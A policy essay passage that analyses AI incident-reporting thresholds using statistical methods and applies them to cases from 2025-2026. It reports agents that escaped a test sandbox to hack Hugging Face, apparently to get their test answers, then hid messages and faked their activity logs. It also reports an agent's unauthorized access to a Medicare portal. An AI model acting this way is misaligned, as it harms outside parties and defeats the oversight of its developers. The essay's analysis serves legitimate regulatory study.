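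Neither kind of adjustment would have predicted a sudden shift such as the twentyfold rise in monthly deepfake incidents. A trend fitted to the preceding quiet years would have been nearly flat.

### Fewer nuclear accidents, but a heavier tail

In the examples so far, only the number of incidents changes. The distribution of their sizes can change too, and nuclear power is a well-documented case.

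Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars. The costs included property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, plus 6 million dollars for each death. They measured frequency as the number of accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars, divided by the number of operating reactors.

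The rate of nuclear reactor accidents fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and then levelled off. By 2015 it was between 0.002 and 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. An average since 1970 would have overstated the current rate because it included the early years, when accidents were more frequent.

Among accidents costing more than 20 million dollars, the median cost fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier. Before 1980, the chance of larger losses fell exponentially with size. After 1980, losses followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about 0.55, which puts ξ at about 1.8 and makes the average loss infinite if there is no upper limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents.

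An analyst in 1980 could have badly underestimated the chance of a very costly accident. An exponential curve with the median of the earlier accidents gives a chance of less than one in a billion that an accident costing more than 20 million dollars will exceed 10 billion. The Pareto curve for the later accidents gives a chance of about one in 30.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 may have caused the change. Better training, control-room simulators and emergency procedures may have prevented many moderate accidents without preventing the rare ones in which failures cascade. They cite other complex systems in which suppressing small failures seems to have left the large ones in place or even increased them.

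The evidence for the break is reasonable but not conclusive. If costs had the same distribution before and after 1980, a difference this large would arise only 1.5% of the time. However, the researchers chose 1980 after seeing an apparent change in the data, so that figure overstates the evidence. They also accept that operators may have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if safety had not changed. They estimated that a year with damage on the scale of Fukushima would occur once in 75 years, but they had only 59 accidents from which to estimate the later tail, and they describe the uncertainty in their return periods as "tremendous".

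Some nuclear experts go further and conclude that the risk is unknowable because the industry changes its reactors after every major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers have long found stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn from experience. The nuclear data only partly support this reply. The distribution of costs was stable from 1980 to 2014, but an analyst in 1980 who expected the earlier pattern to continue would have been wrong.

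A severity scale with a maximum grade can also hide a change in the tail. The International Nuclear Event Scale stops at 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would have needed a grade between 10 and 11 to be consistent with the costs of other accidents.

AI incidents could follow the same pattern if the mix of incidents changes, even if no single kind becomes more severe. Dell'Aira and colleagues show that when independent causes produce incidents at different rates, the overall rate is the sum of the separate rates. Suppose a country has 5 AI accidents a year, of which one in 1,000 costs more than 1 billion dollars, and 1 AI-assisted cyberattack a year, of which one in 20 costs that much. The rate of billion-dollar losses is 5 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.055 a year, or about one every 18 years. If better engineering then halves the accidents while the attacks double, the total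 falls from 6 incidents a year to 4.5, but the rate of billion-dollar losses nearly doubles, to about one every ten years.

A regulator that tracked only the number of incidents would conclude that AI was becoming safer. It would notice the change only if it kept separate records for accidents and attacks, but each record would then contain fewer incidents from which to estimate how likely severe ones are.

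For terrorism, by contrast, the shape of the tail hardly changed as attacks became more frequent. A regulator that reused an old estimate of ξ for AI would be assuming the same is true of AI, and there are not yet enough data to tell whether it is.

### Rates per use and covariates

Growing use can be handled by measuring the return period by amount of use instead of in years. For example, a "ten-year loss" would become a loss that happens once in 10 trillion queries. If use grew eightfold and the risk per query stayed the same, the threshold in the invented record would stay at 646 million dollars. The regulator would receive a report every 15 months instead of every ten years, which correctly reflects the increase in harm.

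If use instead stays constant and each query becomes eight times as risky, the threshold would rise to 3.48 billion dollars, as it would under the original rule. A threshold based on use therefore handles growth in popularity well, but it rises when the technology becomes more dangerous, which is when a regulator most needs reports. Developers could also argue for whichever measure of use made their products look safest. If incidents had risen tenfold, the OpenAI figures would have supported a claim either that risk had risen fivefold or that it had fallen by two-thirds.

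A more flexible approach is to add covariates, which are measured quantities that help to explain why the rate changes. A simple model might be

log λ = a + log(exposure) + b × capability

where λ is the yearly number of incidents, capability is a score on some test of AI systems, and the statistician estimates a and b from the record. Wheatley and colleagues used a model of this kind for nuclear accidents, with the number of reactors as the exposure and the calendar year in place of capability. They had 45 years of data. Even so, their estimate of the current rate depended on whether they started before or after Chernobyl.

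A model like this could help a regulator understand why reports were increasing, but it has several weaknesses as the basis for a legal threshold. Each covariate adds a parameter to estimate from the same few incidents, and forecasting incidents also requires forecasting capability. A developer that disliked the resulting threshold could challenge the choice of capability test. If greater capability made large losses more likely, the calculated threshold would again rise as the danger increased.

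### Freezing, reviewing and capping the threshold

The legislature could also freeze the threshold at its level in a reference year. Developers would have to report any loss that would have been a ten-year loss in, say, 2028. Once the regulator had calculated that figure, it would be a fixed threshold like California's 1 billion dollars, but legislators could explain where it came from. They could also set the thresholds for deaths and dollars so that reaching either was equally rare in the reference year.

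Hydrologists use related measures of change. Rootzén and Katz describe a "flood magnification factor", developed by Vogel and colleagues, which divides the level of a flood with a given return period in a later decade by its level today. Another of Vogel's measures tracks how much the average time between floods of a fixed size has shortened. An AI regulator could keep its threshold fixed and publish this second measure every year. In the invented example, it would report that losses above 646 million dollars used to happen every ten years and now happen every 15 months. That is easier to interpret than a threshold that has risen to 3.48 billion dollars.

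Scheduled reviews address a different problem, which is that the first estimate will be poor because it will rest on a few years of incidents. A regulator should be able to correct it. Rootzén and Katz recommend planning from the start to update regularly as knowledge improves. They consider yearly changes impractical for many engineering projects, because structures such as dikes can't be rebuilt every year. A published dollar figure is much easier to change. But a review that can move the threshold in either direction would reproduce the refitting problem at longer intervals.

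A legal ceiling on the threshold would limit this problem. A ceiling of 1 billion dollars, for example, would take effect after the first doubling. The table below compares the rules after three doublings, when there are 48 recorded incidents a year.

| Rule | Threshold | Average time between reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate from the latest year | $3.48 billion | 10 years |
| Recalculate from a five-year average | $1.66 billion | 4 years |
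| Recalculate, with a ceiling of $1 billion | $1 billion | 2.1 years |
| Measure by use, if only use has grown | $646 million | 15 months |
| Measure by use, if only harm per use has grown | $3.48 billion | 10 years |
| Freeze at the first year's level | $646 million | 15 months |

Besides the design life level, Rootzén and Katz define a "minimax" level, which keeps the risk below a chosen limit in every year of the span. To find it, an engineer calculates the required height for each year and builds to the highest. For the dike, a limit of 0.1% a year gives 12.0 metres. In a reporting rule, a higher threshold gives less protection, so a regulator adapting this idea would have to use the lowest yearly level instead. That would be the first year's level if harm was increasing. If harm was decreasing, the threshold would fall and the regulator would continue to receive smaller cases.

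A statute could let the regulator lower the threshold at a scheduled review but require a vote of the legislature to raise it. This rule would not distinguish a real increase in harm from a poor first estimate. If the first years were unusually quiet, the threshold would start too low and the regulator would be overloaded until legislators acted. Better reporting could also overload the regulator by revealing more cases above the same threshold. Legislators might then reasonably raise the threshold, but they would have to do it in public, with the latest figures in front of them.

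## The four rules applied to incidents of 2025 and 2026

All four rules depend on what counts as one event, which is hard to settle for AI because so many people use the same model. If one flaw seriously injures one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the 120 injuries pass California's threshold only if they count as a single incident.

### Grouping related losses

Hydrologists face a simple version of this problem when a river stays above flood level for a week, because all seven daily readings belong to one flood. Statisticians group such readings by a method called declustering. They choose a minimum gap, such as five days, and put high readings separated by fewer than five days below flood level into the same cluster. They then fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the highest reading from each cluster. If 60 high readings fall into 20 clusters, the yearly rate of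 separate events is a third of the yearly rate of high readings.

A regulator should use the total loss from a cluster, because losses add up. Keeping only the peak makes sense for a dike, which has to hold back the highest water. Suppose a faulty model costs 40 companies 20 million dollars each. In the invented loss record, with the shape parameter ξ at 0.8, each loss on its own has a return period of about three months. The total, 800 million dollars, has a return period of 13 years and would pass the ten-year threshold of 646 million. The regulator would also have to total the losses in each earlier cluster before fitting the curve.

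Reinsurance contracts, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses, often group damage by time. A typical "hours clause" treats all damage from a windstorm within 72 consecutive hours as one event, and the insurer can usually choose when the 72 hours start. The rule is easy to check and suits storms because they are short. But a flaw can stay in an AI model for months and hurt someone every few weeks, so a 72-hour window would split the harm into many small events.

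DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance, groups incidents by cause instead. Incidents that are too small to report on their own count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the usual tests. Gomez and colleagues' escalation framework is similar, with different time windows for technical, capability and contextual causes.

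SB 53 requires the harm to come from "a single incident", and Gomez and colleagues point out that the law has no provision for adding incidents together. A developer could argue that each conversation is a single incident, while a prosecutor could argue that the term covers the release of one defective model.

Grouping injuries by cause can also make an incident too broad. If the cause is defined as "ChatGPT", every injury involving it belongs to the same incident. A narrower test would be whether a single repair would have prevented all the injuries. That test would group 120 injuries from one faulty update into one incident, but not 120 injuries from unrelated bad answers.

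Whatever the test, grouping incidents produces fewer, larger events, which are more likely to pass a fixed-severity or return-period threshold but less likely to set off a rate alarm.

### Five cases and four rules

The table applies one version of each rule to five well-known cases, as though all four rules had been in force everywhere at the time. The fixed-severity threshold is the catastrophic part of SB 53's definition, and the return-period threshold is a ten-year loss. The event list comes from the AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill before Congress. The rate alarm goes off when a harm clearly exceeds its usual frequency.

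| Case | Fixed severity | Ten-year loss | Event list | Rate alarm | Does grouping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | No, on known harm | No answer | Probably yes | Yes, if the usual rate was zero | No |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | No | No answer | No | Yes | Not under these rules |
| Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users | No | No answer | No | Unknown | Only if the law covered this kind of harm |
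| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No answer | Yes | Yes, if the usual rate was zero | Possibly, for the rate alarm |
| Access to a Medicare portal, June 2026 | No, on known harm | No answer | Yes | Yes, if the usual rate was zero | Possibly, for the rate alarm |

The return-period rule can't be applied to any of the five cases, because nobody has published their total losses or has the record needed to calculate a ten-year threshold. A regulator can still conclude without exact totals that neither breach meets the fixed-severity rule, because no public account puts the cost of either one anywhere near 1 billion dollars.

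### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic said that it noticed the campaign in mid-September, and that the spies tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. The company spent about ten days investigating and warning those affected. It could therefore have described the campaign to a regulator within 15 days, but it could not have stated the cost, which would depend on the value of the stolen information.

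California's law was not yet in force, and the campaign might not have qualified as a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight" anyway, because people were directing it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required a report, because it covers capabilities that substantially help cyberattacks on important systems. Under the fixed-severity rule, treating the 30 targets as one campaign does not change the result as long as the losses are unknown.

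### Grok's images and ChatGPT's users

At the start of 2026, thousands of people, acting separately, used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of others, including minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. If that rate had lasted 72 hours, the total would have been about 480,000 images.

The scale was obvious within days, so a 15-day deadline would not have prevented a report. SB 53's threshold is harder to apply because it counts deaths, serious injuries and monetary damage, and an image of this sort may cause none of these. Even a million such images could add up to zero casualties and no clear dollar amount. A return-period threshold could measure severity by the number of images or victims, but it would need years of such counts. A rate alarm would have worked well, because the frequency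 rose so far and so fast that the exact baseline hardly mattered.

The ChatGPT case has no start date from which to count a deadline. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental-health crisis, including the figure of about 500,000 a week. Gomez and colleagues note that people have also reported hospitalisations and deaths. If ChatGPT had contributed to a serious injury for slightly more than one in 10,000 of those users, the total would exceed 50. Nobody knows whether it did, but even then, all the injuries grouped together would not trigger California's catastrophic limb, because harmful conversation is not on the law's list of dangerous conduct.

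A rate alarm is better suited to a continuing harm like this, but one published estimate can't show whether the rate in October 2025 was rising, falling or normal.

### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

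OpenAI's technical report dates that discovery to July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4. When OpenAI made its first announcement in late July, it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. METR, a research nonprofit, published the findings of its independent investigation on August 26, including the number of agents involved, about 700. A report filed by the deadline could have described the event but not its full extent.

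OpenAI handled the other breach more slowly. In June, one of its agents had gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company waited a month after discovering this to tell the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox for the general public. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation. The government still did not know about the breach 15 days after OpenAI discovered it. SB 53 would not have helped much even with a lower threshold, because its reports go to an office in California and not to the victim.

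Both breaches fit the AI Incident Reporting Act, which lists attempts to gain unauthorized access. Its exception for tests would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had asked the models to attack an outside company. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also not a pre-release model.

Whether the rate alarm should go off depends on how the incidents are counted. There were breaches in June and July, and Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. If a regulator considered one such breach a year normal and the breaches were independent, the chance of three or more in three months would be about 0.2%, which would justify an alarm. But if the same weakness in OpenAI's test environments caused all three, a rule like DORA's would group them as one event, and the chance of at least one event in three months is 22%,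 which is not abnormal. A regulator would do better to group related incidents when measuring severity but count them separately when monitoring frequency, and to allow for clusters when setting the alarm level.

The breaches also show how misleading an early estimate of a return period can be. In July 2026, a regulator might have treated the Hugging Face breach as the first of its kind since ChatGPT's release 3.6 years earlier. One event in 3.6 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a return period from eight months to 140 years. The regulator would not have known about the German or Australian breaches, which had already happened. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. By November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading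 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens" of incidents in which models had escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such breaches had looked rare in July partly because companies had seldom disclosed them.

### California's ruling on Hugging Face

The clearest official test of a fixed threshold came at an August 10, 2026, hearing on the breach by the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

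Snow's statement is easy to reconcile with three of the law's four incident categories. Nobody stole model weights. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the known harm was far too small to qualify. The models escaped OpenAI's control, but this counts only if someone is killed or injured.

The deception limb is less clear, because it does not require an injury. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception that could subvert monitoring. The deception would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could argue either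 way. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so the strongest public evidence for this limb was not available when Snow spoke.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said the earlier bill could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent such losses of control. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

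OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would probably have fit that description, regardless of casualties or financial losses.

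In the EU, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They add that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. Nobody died, and the breach may not have caused any of the other harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

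### Did the threshold work as intended?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Legislators set a high threshold so that the state would hear about only the worst events, and a breach with no known deaths and no large known loss was not one of them. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) describes the recent escapes as failures of badly built test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. On that view, the escapes are ordinary security failures, and other laws already cover some failures of that kind. CNA lists a federal rule that public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and laws in all 50 states on breaches of personal data.

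OpenAI publicly announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within days of discovering it, well before California's 15-day deadline. An SB 53 report would have gone to the state in confidence, so the public would not have seen it at first.

The argument that the threshold failed starts from the law's purpose. In the act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says that reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A group of models that can leave its test environment and attack another company without being asked is a clear example. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. A rule that leaves out this breach gives policymakers less evidence than newspapers gave their readers.

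The bill's supporters had also described it more broadly. Before legislators narrowed the definition, a 2025 press release from the California State Senate gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Under the July 2025 version, Hugging Face's cleanup costs might have been enough to meet the definition.

The first reading is right about the text, since the emergency office appears to have applied the numbers as legislators wrote them, but I find the second more persuasive. The rule did little harm to the emergency response because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, but it failed as a way to learn from the incident. Luckily, OpenAI chose to publish a report and let outsiders investigate, which made this failure matter less, but it also set the investigators' limits. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18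 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A regulator with a mandatory report could have asked about the earlier activity and the company's response.

Thallam's argument does not really count against reporting either. If old, familiar mistakes caused the escapes, other developers may be making them too and would benefit from a report. The article also describes an incident-reporting regime as something Congress could plausibly create.

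### What California has changed since

As of December 2, 2026, the threshold had not changed since the hearing. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) quotes the order as seeking to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara that the research organization GovAI published the same day, goes further. It recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

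California's recommendations, published on November 18, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Only a wider definition could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, since the deadline applies only to incidents that already qualify. In the same week, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

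Four lawmakers have since drafted bills based on the recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom planned an order to let agencies prepare for the bills before they pass. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting". A vote in 2026 is unlikely. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert, told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that the new legislature would meet for about two hours on December 7 and then break until January 4.

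The federal government has moved in the same direction without passing a law. After Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The requirement sets a deadline but no threshold, so the process will still need a definition of which incidents count.

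### The ten-incident stress test

Gomez and colleagues ran a broader test before the Hugging Face breach. They applied their eight criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence an assessor would have had. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The espionage campaign; Grok's images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the deliberate seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda |
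| Alert (2) | An exposed database of an online platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user |

The Grok and chatbot incidents escalated because individual cases were grouped. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single Grok image might reach level 2 or 3 on their five-level severity scale, while the whole pattern reached 4 or 5. They treated the chatbot conversations the same way. The influence campaign case also combined several entries from the AI Incident Database. It escalated because of its pattern, its spread across borders and the difficulty of undoing the damage.

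These results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Escalation requires level 4 in at least one category, but by the scale's numerical descriptions, Grok's images and the chatbot harms each reached only level 3, in several categories. The framework has no way to combine scores across categories. An assessor who followed the numbers strictly would probably have issued alerts for both, which would give three escalations, four alerts and three discards.

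The espionage case is debatable too. It escalated immediately, but none of the framework's immediate triggers plainly describes spies who misuse a working product.

According to Gomez and colleagues, existing laws miss such incidents because they usually apply only after harm is confirmed, treat each incident separately, assume a harm has a clear beginning, or use terms too vague to test. SB 53's figures are precise, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could still fall below both.

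The two alerts show what a high threshold misses. Researchers who found the exposed database could reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but a criminal who found the database first could have caused level 4 or 5 harm. An alert would have let other platforms check for the same weakness.

A reporting duty on developers would not have caught every incident on the list. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, and no AI company would have found the pattern in its logs. One of the operations used more than 280 websites to plant propaganda in training data. An audit then found that ten major chatbots repeated the propaganda 33% of the time.

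Both of OpenAI's breaches would have met these criteria for immediate escalation, as a loss of developer control. The framework would therefore have escalated all five cases in the earlier table, on its designers' own scoring, while SB 53 did not clearly require a report of any of them. These cases are little evidence about false alarms, because people study them for being serious. The designers also chose the ten test incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. To measure how many unnecessary escalations the criteria produce, somebody would have to apply them to a few hundred random ordinary incidents.

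One discarded case involved a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, and the company did not alert the authorities. The framework's definition of an AI incident excludes the case because AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack. But a timely report would have been more useful to the police than most of the reports that the criteria would produce.
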